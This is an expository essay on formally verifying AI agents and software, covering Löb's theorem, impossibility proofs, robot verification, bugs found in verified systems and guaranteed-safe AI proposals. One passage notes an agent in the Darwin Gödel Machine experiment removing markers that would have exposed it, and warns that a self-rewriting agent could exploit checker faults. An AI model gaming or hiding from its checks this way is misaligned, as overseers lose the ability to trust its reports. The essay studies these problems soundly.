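If S is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A theory that proved its own consistency would prove that "0 = 1" has no proof, and hence that if "0 = 1" has a proof, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This does not make its proofs unreliable, and a stronger theory can show that they are sound. For example, mathematicians can prove in set theory that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true.

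In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, a problem for an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent could try to reason that any action the successor takes will achieve the goal, because the successor will have proved that it does. But this reasoning requires the agent's theory to prove that everything the theory proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it cannot do so in general.

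As Hibbard explains, an agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ consist of Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈. After 100 replacements, the agent has only T₀ and can't approve a successor that also uses T₀.

The obstacle arises when the builder doesn't know what the successor will do and has to rely on the successor's future proofs. If the successor contains a fixed braking routine, the builder can prove directly that the routine is safe.

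Benja Fallenstein, who took part in research workshops on the problem, defends this work in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She calls the proof-based agent a "toy model" and does not expect a realistic AI to prove that its actions will lead to good outcomes, but she gives two reasons the model may still be useful.

One reason is that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, and similar arguments cause trouble for simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Later work weakens this reason. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents could preserve their properties over time. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected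 utility.

Fallenstein's other reason is that an AI might rewrite itself billions of times. It would have at least a 99% chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites if each rewrite had less than a one in 100 billion chance of failing, since 10⁹ × 10⁻¹¹ = 1%. Nobody can run enough tests to confirm such a low failure rate, least of all for situations the AI has never been in. She considers machine-checked proof the only known way to become that confident of an abstract conclusion.

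But a proof makes only the reasoning this reliable. If the premises about the hardware fail once in a million rewrites, the whole process can fail that often too. To allow for this, Fallenstein would use logic to prove how a program behaves on ideal hardware, then use probability and error correction for the real machine. For example, she imagines a theorem that an image-processing program works correctly if certain assumptions hold, where those assumptions have held in a very large number of cases.

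### A finite universe and the cost of checking it

Hibbard replies that agents do not need theories of infinite sets. He uses a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd to estimate that the universe can have at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ different states over the next trillion years. Everything an agent has to reason about to achieve its goals would then belong to a finite domain.

In a theory with a finite domain, a program can settle every sentence by replacing "for all" and "there is" with a list of cases. In arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where counting starts again from 0 after 2, 1 + 2 = 0. A program needs at most nine additions to confirm that every number in this arithmetic can be added to some number to give 0. A theory like this is consistent, complete and decidable. The theory has no sentence that expresses its own consistency, because that sentence would be about all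 proofs and the domain has too few numbers to label them. Hibbard found no version of Gödel's theorems for such theories.

The reply removes the obstacle in principle, but there are usually far too many cases to list. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hibbard admits that an agent may lack the resources to check every case. It would then have to search for ordinary proofs, and it would not find all of them. Melo and colleagues also point out that exhaustively checking one finite computer takes a much larger one, which would itself need checking.

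The self-reference argument also applies to questions about a finite number of steps. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system A that never gives a wrong answer but may answer "don't know". They construct a program that queries A on whether the program itself will run for more than T steps. The program stops at once if A answers yes, and otherwise runs forever.

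If A answered yes well before step T, the program would stop before step T, making the answer wrong. A therefore has to use nearly all T steps or answer "don't know". An outsider who assumes that A is never wrong can prove in a few lines that the program runs for more than T steps. A cannot find a shortcut even when T is a trillion and everything is therefore finite.

Lloyd found a similar limit for agents that must decide within a fixed time. According to *Free Agency and Determinism*, he showed that a program can predict all their decisions, but that, because of self-reference, any general method takes longer to predict some decisions than the agent is allowed for making them.

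These results concern methods that must work for every program. A short proof about one well-chosen program can cover an enormous number of states, as the formula v²/2b covers every possible speed of the cart.

Hibbard does not think finite theories would give an agent certainty about the world. He argues that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is reliable, and is no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation.

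### What two impossibility proofs assume

Panigrahy and Sharan's more ambitious main result is that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and a trusted system as one that people assume is safe. Under their definition, an AGI must have some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

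In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. A program queries A about whether the program itself will stop, then runs forever if A answers yes and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, so the program stops. A human who assumes that A is safe can prove this, but A can never give the right answer, so it is not an AGI by the paper's definition.

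The human succeeds because of an extra premise, "A is safe". If A adopted this premise and announced what follows from it, the program would run forever and the premise would be false. Likewise, a particular mathematician could not give the right answer about a program that consulted her in the same way, but A could if it had the premise that she never makes false claims.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also accept that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that other definitions of the three terms might be compatible. They tried letting a system give probabilities that could be off by up to 0.25, but this did not help. For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with at least 99% probability, but on which the system has to abstain.

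Their theorem limits what a safe system can answer, but people can still prove that a system is safe. For example, a system that always answers "don't know" is safe by their definition, and the proof takes one line.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims more broadly, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can certify a general, self-modifying AI as persistently safe. For unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. To extend the claim to finite machines, he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950), by which no program can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. Such a list would solve Turing's halting problem, because a program's complete run can be described by a sentence that is true in some finite structure only if the program stops.

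He concedes that the question is decidable for any one finite structure, although deciding it may take impractically long. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general method. For some programs, we can still prove that they never send a command to the motors on a computer of any size, without checking each computer separately.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification assumes that the rule for rewriting programs turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under that assumption, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. But if the axioms are true, a rule that installs only rewrites with a valid proof of safety never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem does not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule in such ways avoids the theorem but sacrifices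 some capacity for self-improvement.

The theorem also requires the rule to treat two programs alike whenever they do the same thing, however different their code. A rule that edits source code usually won't satisfy this condition.

From this theorem he infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a certificate of lasting safety. This does not follow, because a proof about one program does not require a procedure that works for every program. Suppose a robot lowers its own top speed by 1% every night. Its behaviour never stops changing, but a short proof shows that it will never exceed its original top speed. The same rewriting rule could ruin other robots, as the theorem requires, without affecting this one.

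He also argues that a verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so a program could behave well on those and badly on others. This limits testing, but a proof about the code can cover every input. For example, a program whose only instruction is "output 0" will output 0 even on inputs that nobody has tried.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by another AI would not help, because a supervisor strong enough to audit a general AI would be just as hard to verify. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and he agrees that the checker can stay fast if the AI has to supply a proof with each action. The AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

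### Agents built to halt

Melo and colleagues instead conclude from Rice's theorem that designers should build AI systems that always stop, because questions about such systems become decidable. If a program takes an input of L bits and always finishes, someone can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. For L = 30, that takes about a billion runs. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so checking every such image would take about 10²³⁶ runs, which is too many to carry out.

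They therefore prefer a filter much like Jilk's. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless default that the judge accepts. The complete system then satisfies the judge by construction, whatever the program inside it does. The filter requires extra computation, and the system sometimes returns a useless answer.

An agent, however, runs such a program in a loop, which may go on forever even if every step finishes. Every step of the robot that tests Goldbach's conjecture finishes, yet nobody knows whether it will ever hit the wall. But the question can be answered for a limited period. Computers have tested all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so a robot that tested a thousand of them a second would avoid the wall for about 63 million years, far longer than a service life of ten years. Melo and colleagues suggest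 a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a finite limit does not remove the difficulty, because a self-modifying system could turn into any of infinitely many finite machines. That is true of a system that can keep acquiring memory, but a robot with a fixed terabyte of memory remains a single finite machine however often it rewrites its software, because the software is stored in that memory. He also objects that checking even one finite machine can be intractable. This does apply to the robot, so its designers would still need a short proof instead of an exhaustive check.

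Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes the question of whether a system is aligned with what people want decidable, but does not make the system aligned. They also take the judge function as given. For a robot, this function would receive sensor readings and a proposed motor command, and would have to accept or reject the command before the robot carried it out. To approve "continue at 10 m/s" with an obstacle 12 m ahead, it would need information about how well the wheels grip the floor.

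## What does a proof establish when its assumptions may be false?

A judge function with no information about the floor can determine whether "continue at 10 m/s" is right for a robot that believes the floor is dry, but not whether the command is safe. Some researchers therefore prove that an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and treat the truth of those beliefs as a separate question.

### Proving choices instead of outcomes

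*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a rescue robot, satellites and a car's cruise control. Each system has a control part, which runs the sensors and motors, and a decision-making part, which the paper calls a rational agent. This is a program that stores explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and has rules for acting on them. It works with statements such as "a thruster is broken" and leaves quantities such as fuel pressure to the control part.

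A typical safety requirement for the whole system is

□ ¬bad,

which means that at all future moments, nothing bad happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

□ B ¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes that". The new requirement concerns only what is in the agent's memory. A proof of it needs a list of what the sensors might report, but no laws about how the world produces those reports.

Their proofs use model checking, in which a computer tests whether a formula holds in every possible run of a system. Here the computer runs the agent's actual code, so nobody has to trust that a simplified description matches it.

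The rescue robot searches for a person buried in rubble, on a grid of three squares by three. Its sensor detects the person only if both are in the same square. The robot moves to a square it has not checked, and repeats this until it sees someone or believes that the whole area is empty. The proof that it will find the person has three stages:

1. Check the decisions. Whenever the robot consults its sensor, the model checker explores both possible reports, "human" and "no human". It confirms that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in each of the nine squares.
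2. State the assumptions. The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square. It believes it is in a given square exactly when it is. The human stays in one square.
3. Combine the two. Suppose the human is in the top left square and the robot never believes it sees anyone. By stage 1, it will eventually believe it is in the top left square. Since its motors work, it really is there, and since its sensor works, it then believes it sees the human. This contradicts what we supposed. So at some moment the robot believes it sees the human, and because the sensor works, they are in the same square at that moment.

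The same reasoning works for any other square, and an automatic prover confirmed the result for the whole grid.

The proof fails without the assumption that the human stays still. The human could crawl from a square the robot has not reached into one it has already marked as empty. The robot would then check the remaining squares, conclude that the area is empty, and leave the human under the rubble. Its choices would all be right given its beliefs, and it would still satisfy another property that Dennis and colleagues proved, that it believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

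Dennis and colleagues then add a second robot, which lifts rubble. They prove separately that the searcher sends a message if it finds someone, and that once the lifter receives such a message, it comes to believe it has freed the person. To combine the two results, they must assume that messages always arrive. In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. The sensors might never report this, so Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the lifter will form an intention to free the person, unless it already believes the person is free.

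A proof about the robots and the building together would also need assumptions about sensors, radio and people. Dennis and colleagues argue that such assumptions are usually buried in an executable model, where even its builders may overlook them. In their method, each assumption is a separate formula in the theorem.

### Provably good intentions

Jilk objects that this kind of proof establishes only that an agent has good intentions. He is criticizing a 2013 paper in which Fisher, Dennis and a colleague proposed the method. He imagines an agent with a small component that can output either G, for "I will choose a good action", or B, for "I will choose a bad one". The developers build the component to always output G. They can easily prove that it does, but the rest of the agent determines what happens.

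Jilk accepts that the layered design of Fisher and his co-authors is less empty than this, but he thinks it still leaves out the hard part, which is how an agent interprets what it perceives and carries out what it decides. An agent might also change its intentions halfway through an action.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". The disagreement is over whether such a guarantee is worth having, which depends on what further assumptions are needed to reach a claim about the world. For Jilk's component, we must assume that the agent acts well whenever the component outputs G, which is the whole of the original problem. For the rescue robot, we must make assumptions about one sensor and the motors, and assume that the person stays still. Engineers can test the sensor by hiding volunteers in a mock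 collapsed building, and they can see at once that the assumption about the person is doubtful, because trapped people sometimes move.

The division also helps investigators after an accident. If the robot leaves someone behind and the proof about its decisions is sound, they can concentrate on the sensor, the motors and the person's movements.

For some beliefs, however, justifying the remaining assumption is as hard as solving the original problem. Suppose a chatbot answers only when it believes the answer will mislead nobody. A proof that it follows this rule would establish little about its users unless its beliefs about them were accurate, and to show that they were, its designers would again need the laws governing what people believe. Jilk's objection is therefore much stronger against proofs about general AI, his main concern, than against proofs about a robot on a grid.

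### An older dispute about programs

Computer scientists and philosophers argued for decades about whether anyone can prove a running program correct. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification would never play the part in software engineering that proof plays in mathematics. They argued in part that real programs inevitably change and have very complex specifications.

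The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different objection at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) considers what a correctness proof would have meant for the American missile warning system of 1960, which mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). A correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification is itself a model of the world. If its writers forgot that the moon reflects radar, a program could meet the specification and still raise a false alarm.

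The philosopher James Fetzer made the most general version of the argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare had written that, in principle, people could deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text alone. Fetzer replied that this confuses an ideal machine with a physical one. We can prove theorems about instructions for an ideal machine because definitions fix what each instruction does. But what a physical processor does depends on causes such as voltage and heat, and only observation can support claims about those.

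His paper provoked angry replies. Looking back at the dispute in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) points out that physicists also deduce claims about the world, such as E = mc², a theorem with dramatic physical consequences. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing software because they had a proof. He prefers his colleague Avra Cohn's critique, published a year after Fetzer's, which attacked particular claims that exaggerated what people had verified.

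Fetzer is right that no proof about a physical machine is purely deductive, since such a proof needs the axiom that the machine behaves like the ideal one. Hoare allowed for this in the same 1969 paper, saying that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in a proved program. But Fetzer's point applies equally to an engineer's calculation of how much weight a bridge can carry. An engineer who has good grounds for the axioms has equally good grounds for whatever follows from them.

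Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, likewise separate deductive statements about a model from inductive statements about the world, such as "this system is secure". They add that nobody calls a bridge "formally verified", although civil engineers use mathematics for much the same purpose.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, goes further and claims that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. The Warsaw accident fits her claim, since the braking software worked as specified.

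Both sides accept that a proof needs premises about the physical machine, but they disagree about how much doubt remains after a proof. This question is partly empirical, because people have since searched for faults in systems that had been proved correct.

### Sixteen bugs

The most detailed search concerned distributed systems, in which several computers have to keep consistent data even if some crash or the network loses messages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code each. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that caused network and disk problems that operating systems permit, such as a packet arriving twice.

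They found 16 bugs:

| Where the fault was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Proof tools | 3 | After an internal crash, the tools reported any program as correct |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None in more than eight months of work |

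The protocols are the rules the computers use to reach agreement, and they are the most intricate part of such a system. The developers confirmed all the problems but did not consider one of the specification problems a bug.

Other cases, mostly from computer security, involve the same kinds of fault.

### False assumptions

Each proof relied on assumptions about the connecting code, and 11 of the 16 bugs violated those assumptions. Nine of them made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, client A stored the word "NA" under one key and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered A's first packet again, which overwrote "Request" with "NA". Client C could now see the reply but not the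 request that prompted it, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties they assumed. That conditional statement is true, and so is the statement that the cart stops in time if the floor is dry.

One of Verdi's crashes came from code that its tools had generated from a proved function. A server that had fallen behind could ask another server for a list of the requests it had missed. If there were more than about 500,000, the function that built the list ran out of memory and the sending server crashed. The proof covered the contents of the list, but not how much memory the function would use.

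Assumptions about hardware are harder to check because so few people know every detail of a processor. In 2012, Murray and others finished a proof that seL4 prevents separated programs from passing information to each other through stored data. The proof had taken about three and a half person-years. They warned that it might not cover a part of the processor that the kernel never reads and does not clear. Within a month of this warning, a researcher, Anna Lyons, had found such a part. The model of the processor left it out because the kernel never used it. The kernel also did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another.

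In that case, the people who wrote the proof had identified the danger. In others, an assumption seemed so obvious that hardly anyone noticed it. Proofs about software had assumed that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that row-hammer attacks make this false, because a program can change cells by reading neighbouring ones very rapidly. In early 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that processors which guess their next instructions leave traces of their wrong guesses in a small, fast memory called a cache. A valid proof that a piece of code affects only certain parts of the cache could therefore be wrong about many of the processors then in use.

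### Requirements that left something out

IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although its program did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off its detection of repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification, even though a bank using it might have made the same payment twice. The developers already knew of this gap in the specification and added a comment to say so.

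Cryptography has an older and stranger example, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* recounts. In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption system in which the receiver multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product n. To encrypt a number m, the sender computes

c = m² mod n,

the remainder after dividing m² by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can find the square roots of c. Rabin proved that anyone else who could decrypt such messages could also find the primes, a task that experts believe is too hard for large n, though nobody has proved this.

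A small example shows how the proof works. Let n = 77. You choose a number, say 10, compute 10² mod 77 = 23, and give 23 to whoever claims to be able to decrypt messages. The number 23 has four square roots modulo 77, which are 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the decrypter cannot know which one you started from. If the answer is 45, you subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, so 77 = 7 × 11. The answer 32 also works, because 32 − 10 = 22 shares the factor 11 with 77. The answers 10 and 67 do not help you factor 77, so you need two attempts on average.

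The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon saw that an attacker could use the method in Rabin's proof to break the system. If an attacker tricks the receiver into decrypting the number 23 and revealing the result, the receiver plays the role of the decrypter in the proof, and the attacker can find the primes in the same way. Rabin's theorem was correct, but his definition of security did not cover attackers who can choose a message and see it decrypted.

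In 2017, the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a similar gap in the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections. Years earlier, other researchers had proved that the handshake keeps its encryption key secret. When a device receives the third message, it sends a fourth to confirm, then installs the key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. If an attacker blocked the confirmation, the router sent the third message again, and many devices reinstalled the key and reset the counter.

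The counter matters because a device encrypts each packet p by combining it with a string of bits k, which it computes from the key and the counter. The operation, written ⊕, flips a bit of p wherever k has a 1. After a reset, the device uses the same k for a second packet, and an attacker who combines the two encrypted packets gets

(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

The secret string cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet, which is often easy, can work out the contents of the other. The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem about its secrecy remained true. But nobody had required devices to install each key only once.

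A robot's safety requirements can omit a kind of harm, just as a security proof can omit a kind of attacker. Security researchers have a better chance of learning about such omissions, because people constantly try to break their systems and publish the results. The designers of a new kind of agent might not discover an omission until it leads to an accident.

### Errors in tools and proofs

One of the 16 bugs was in the program that built IronFleet. This program read the verifier's report to check whether the proof had succeeded. If the prover crashed, the report contained an extra message about the crash, but the program stopped reading before that message and reported success, even if the code being verified asserted something false. The prover that came with IronFleet did crash on some computers because of a packaging mistake.

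None of the three tool bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues mention that the correctness of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. This would also be a concern for an agent like the Gödel machine, which searches for rewrites that its checker will accept. If the checker had a fault like IronFleet's, the agent might find that fault before it found a real improvement. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did something similar when it removed the markers that would have exposed it.

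Proofs that people check by eye can also be wrong. MIRI describes a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and others published in 2007 with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and others showed that the scheme was easy to break because of an error in a proof only four pages long. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. Yudkowsky, whom MIRI quotes, argues that if the axioms are consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. A human reader is more likely to miss an error in a longer proof.

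Chlipala (2018) explains in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* why a proof checker deserves more trust than the systems whose proofs it checks. The core of a checker is a short program that compares each step of a proof with a small set of rules. The same core can check proofs about a processor, a compiler or a network protocol, so one careful inspection of it benefits them all. The fault in IronFleet's tools shows that the inspection must also cover the programs that report the checker's result.

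### What proof prevented

Fonseca and colleagues also looked at four widely used distributed systems without proofs. They collected 555 serious bugs that users and developers had reported within one year. Twelve of these were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The three systems with proofs had no protocol bugs.

They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the systems without proofs were larger, did much more and had many more users. The same caution applies to the protocols, because a small team searched the proved prototypes for eight months, while thousands of people had used the other systems every day.

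A study of compilers gives a fairer comparison, because it tested them all in the same way. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the language C, had proved that most stages of its translation preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years feeding random C programs to 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, which they describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Fonseca and colleagues report that 11 of these bugs were in CompCert. Its wrong translations came from the front end, the stage that first reads the program, and no proof covered that stage at the time.

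The middle stages of a compiler rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). By early 2011, they could no longer make CompCert's newest version produce a wrong translation, even after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof did what its developers wanted, since the same tests had exposed wrong translations in every other compiler.

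Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that a single programming mistake is enough to cause a fault in ordinary software, but in proved software there must also be a mistake in the specification or the tools that hides the first. One mistake is still enough in the code and assumptions outside the proof.

Even a weak theorem can rule out many faults. Chlipala considers a program that finds the shortest route through a network. We could prove that it returns the shortest route, that it returns some route, or only that it returns a list of places in the network. One of the most common kinds of attack overwrites a program's memory. If an attacker could do that here, the program could return anything, so even the weakest of these theorems would be false. A proof of any of them therefore rules out the attack, even if nobody thought of it when writing the proof. Such a proof does not rule out attacks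 like Spectre, which leak secrets without changing the output. Chlipala concludes that theorems should also cover timing and hardware.

He has another reason for including the hardware. If one team proves a program correct and another proves a processor correct, both rely on a description of the processor's instructions, and that description may contain mistakes. Joining the proofs produces a theorem about only the whole machine's inputs and outputs. A serious mistake in the description would prevent the proofs from fitting together, so nobody has to take the description on trust any longer.

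The study of distributed systems supports him. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three and was the only one without bugs in its connecting code. Five of the other systems' 11 bugs were in code for communication, which proofs could have covered too. Some proved code is also in everyday use. Google's Chrome browser sets up most of its secure connections using cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs, from a project Chlipala worked on.

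For an agent, this method can remove assumptions about everything inside the machine, up to the signals from the sensors and the commands to the motors. Nobody can prove that a floor follows its specification and then join that proof to the robot's, because a floor has no program that determines its behaviour. People therefore still have to trust the environment axioms, however much of the machine has been verified.

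### Reading the fine print

Murray and van Oorschot compare the assumptions of a proof to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018, they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explained that its proofs did not guarantee this. Even experts need time to work out what a proof covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them he had needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

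A proof's list of assumptions still has a practical use. One of seL4's developers explained that the proof rules out 7,500 lines of C code as a place where an attacker might find a weakness. That leaves the assumptions for people to examine.

But proving something about a system can also require changing the system. The theorem that seL4 keeps programs from communicating assumes that devices such as keyboards and network cards cannot interrupt the processor, so anyone relying on it has to switch interrupts off and have software repeatedly check each device for events. Two researchers added a message to the network protocol WireGuard to make it easier to prove secure, which also made the protocol slower. Murray and van Oorschot say that it is unclear to outsiders whether the extra message prevents any real attack. Similarly, making the robot brake whenever someone comes within 7 m keeps the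 proof simple but makes the robot less useful.

Strictly, a theorem implies nothing when one of its premises is false. In practice, a false assumption on a long list undermines only the conclusions that used it. If the rescue robots' radio fails, there is no longer a proof that the lifter will free anyone. But the proof that the searcher finds a stationary human doesn't rely on the radio, so it still applies.

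The theorem about seL4 assumes that interrupts are off, so it doesn't cover someone who needs interrupts, even if they want only an assurance that programs cannot pass information through memory. Murray and van Oorschot expect that much of the same reasoning could establish this narrower assurance, but when they wrote, nobody had proved a version without the assumption.

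## Can a proof rest on an approximate model of the world?

Designers who doubt an assumption can replace it with a weaker one that is more likely to be true. "The cart brakes at exactly 5 m/s²" was false on the mopped floor, but "the cart brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more" is true on both the dry floor and the wet one. A set of such assumptions can form a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that takes the place of the missing axioms. The model can leave out most of the world and still support a proof, as long as its errors never understate the danger.

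### Erring on the safe side

An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and usually more. Let f(s, a) be the state that really follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let F(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows. The model is an over-approximation if

f(s, a) ∈ F(s, a) for every state s and action a.

Suppose someone proves that, from any starting state the model allows, no sequence of steps allowed by F leads to a collision. F allows every real step, so the proof covers the real history. The agent therefore never collides, even though nobody knows f.

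For the cart, suppose b can be anywhere from 2.5 to 5 m/s² and can change as the cart crosses from a dry patch to a wet one. Let x be the distance covered since braking began and u the current speed. The sum x + u²/5 is the earlier invariant with b = 2.5. As the cart brakes, x grows at the rate u, and u²/5 shrinks at the rate 2ub/5, which is at least u because b is at least 2.5. The sum therefore never increases. It starts at 0 + 10²/5 = 20, so the cart stops within 20 m on every floor in the range.

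The proof requires 20 m of clearance, although 10 m would be enough on a dry floor, so guaranteeing safety makes the cart less useful. If the clearance is only 12 m, the cart must stay below √(2 × 2.5 × 12) ≈ 7.7 m/s, whereas on a floor known to be dry it could go almost 11 m/s. If the floor is wet one day a year, the cart's speed limit is nearly 30% lower than it needs to be on the other 364 days.

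A more accurate model can be worse for a proof. The midpoint of the range, b = 3.75, gives a stopping distance of 13.3 m, which is closer than 20 m is to the actual distance on a dry day. But this model predicts that a cart with 14 m of clearance will stop in time, even though it would crash on the wet floor.

The range is still an environment axiom. If spilled oil lowers b to 1, the cart needs 50 m of clearance. The designers could widen the range to include oil, but if the range includes b = 0, no clearance is enough and the cart can never move. The Gödel machine had the same problem when its set of possible environments was too broad.

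### When nobody can list the variables

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains that over-approximation has worked well for software such as device drivers, where the boundary between system and environment is clear. But for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. Even if someone could, a model loose enough to cover all real traffic behavior would probably produce too many spurious bug reports, meaning reports of crashes that can happen in the model but not on the road. For example, if the model lets every nearby car swerve at any moment, a verifier will find a crash for almost any driving program.

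They suggest that designers instead work back from the requirement to find an assumption that guarantees it and that the car can check while it drives. The earlier axiom that the cart brakes at 4.2 m/s² or more is one such assumption.

Ideally, the proof would rest on the weakest assumption about the environment that is enough to prove safety. But that assumption is simply that the environment is one in which the cart does not crash, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to drive. Seshia and colleagues therefore accept a stronger assumption if a machine can monitor it efficiently and a person can understand it.

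An assumption about braking covers causes of slipping that nobody thought of, but it doesn't cover other kinds of events, such as a box falling off a shelf in front of the cart.

### Probabilities, and doubts about them

Designers can recover some of a system's usefulness by accepting a small risk. Suppose the cart brakes at 5 m/s² in 98% of emergency stops, at 4 m/s² in 1.9% and at 2.5 m/s² in the remaining 0.1%. From 10 m/s it then needs 10 m, 12.5 m or 20 m to stop. If its owner accepts a 0.5% chance of a collision per stop, 13 m of clearance is enough, because only 0.1% of stops need more than that.

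Now suppose the 0.1% comes from so few measurements that the true figure could be as high as 1%. Then nobody can prove that a clearance of 13 m meets the owner's limit, and the clearance goes back to 20 m, which is what it was before probabilities were used.

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, in which taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Seshia and colleagues recommend a version called a convex Markov decision process, which allows a range of probabilities where the exact values are uncertain. A guarantee must then hold for the worst values in the range, much as an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst distribution in a set.

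### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Seshia and Russell, combines these ideas in a general proposal for a system with three components besides the AI itself. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

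The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover all the AI's potential effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them. Where over-approximation isn't feasible, the guarantee depends on an ordinary estimate, which may underestimate the danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. These are some of the grades:

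| Component | Lowest grade | Some grades in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | 5: none; the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: formal rules for limited properties; 6: formal rules for comprehensive ones | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
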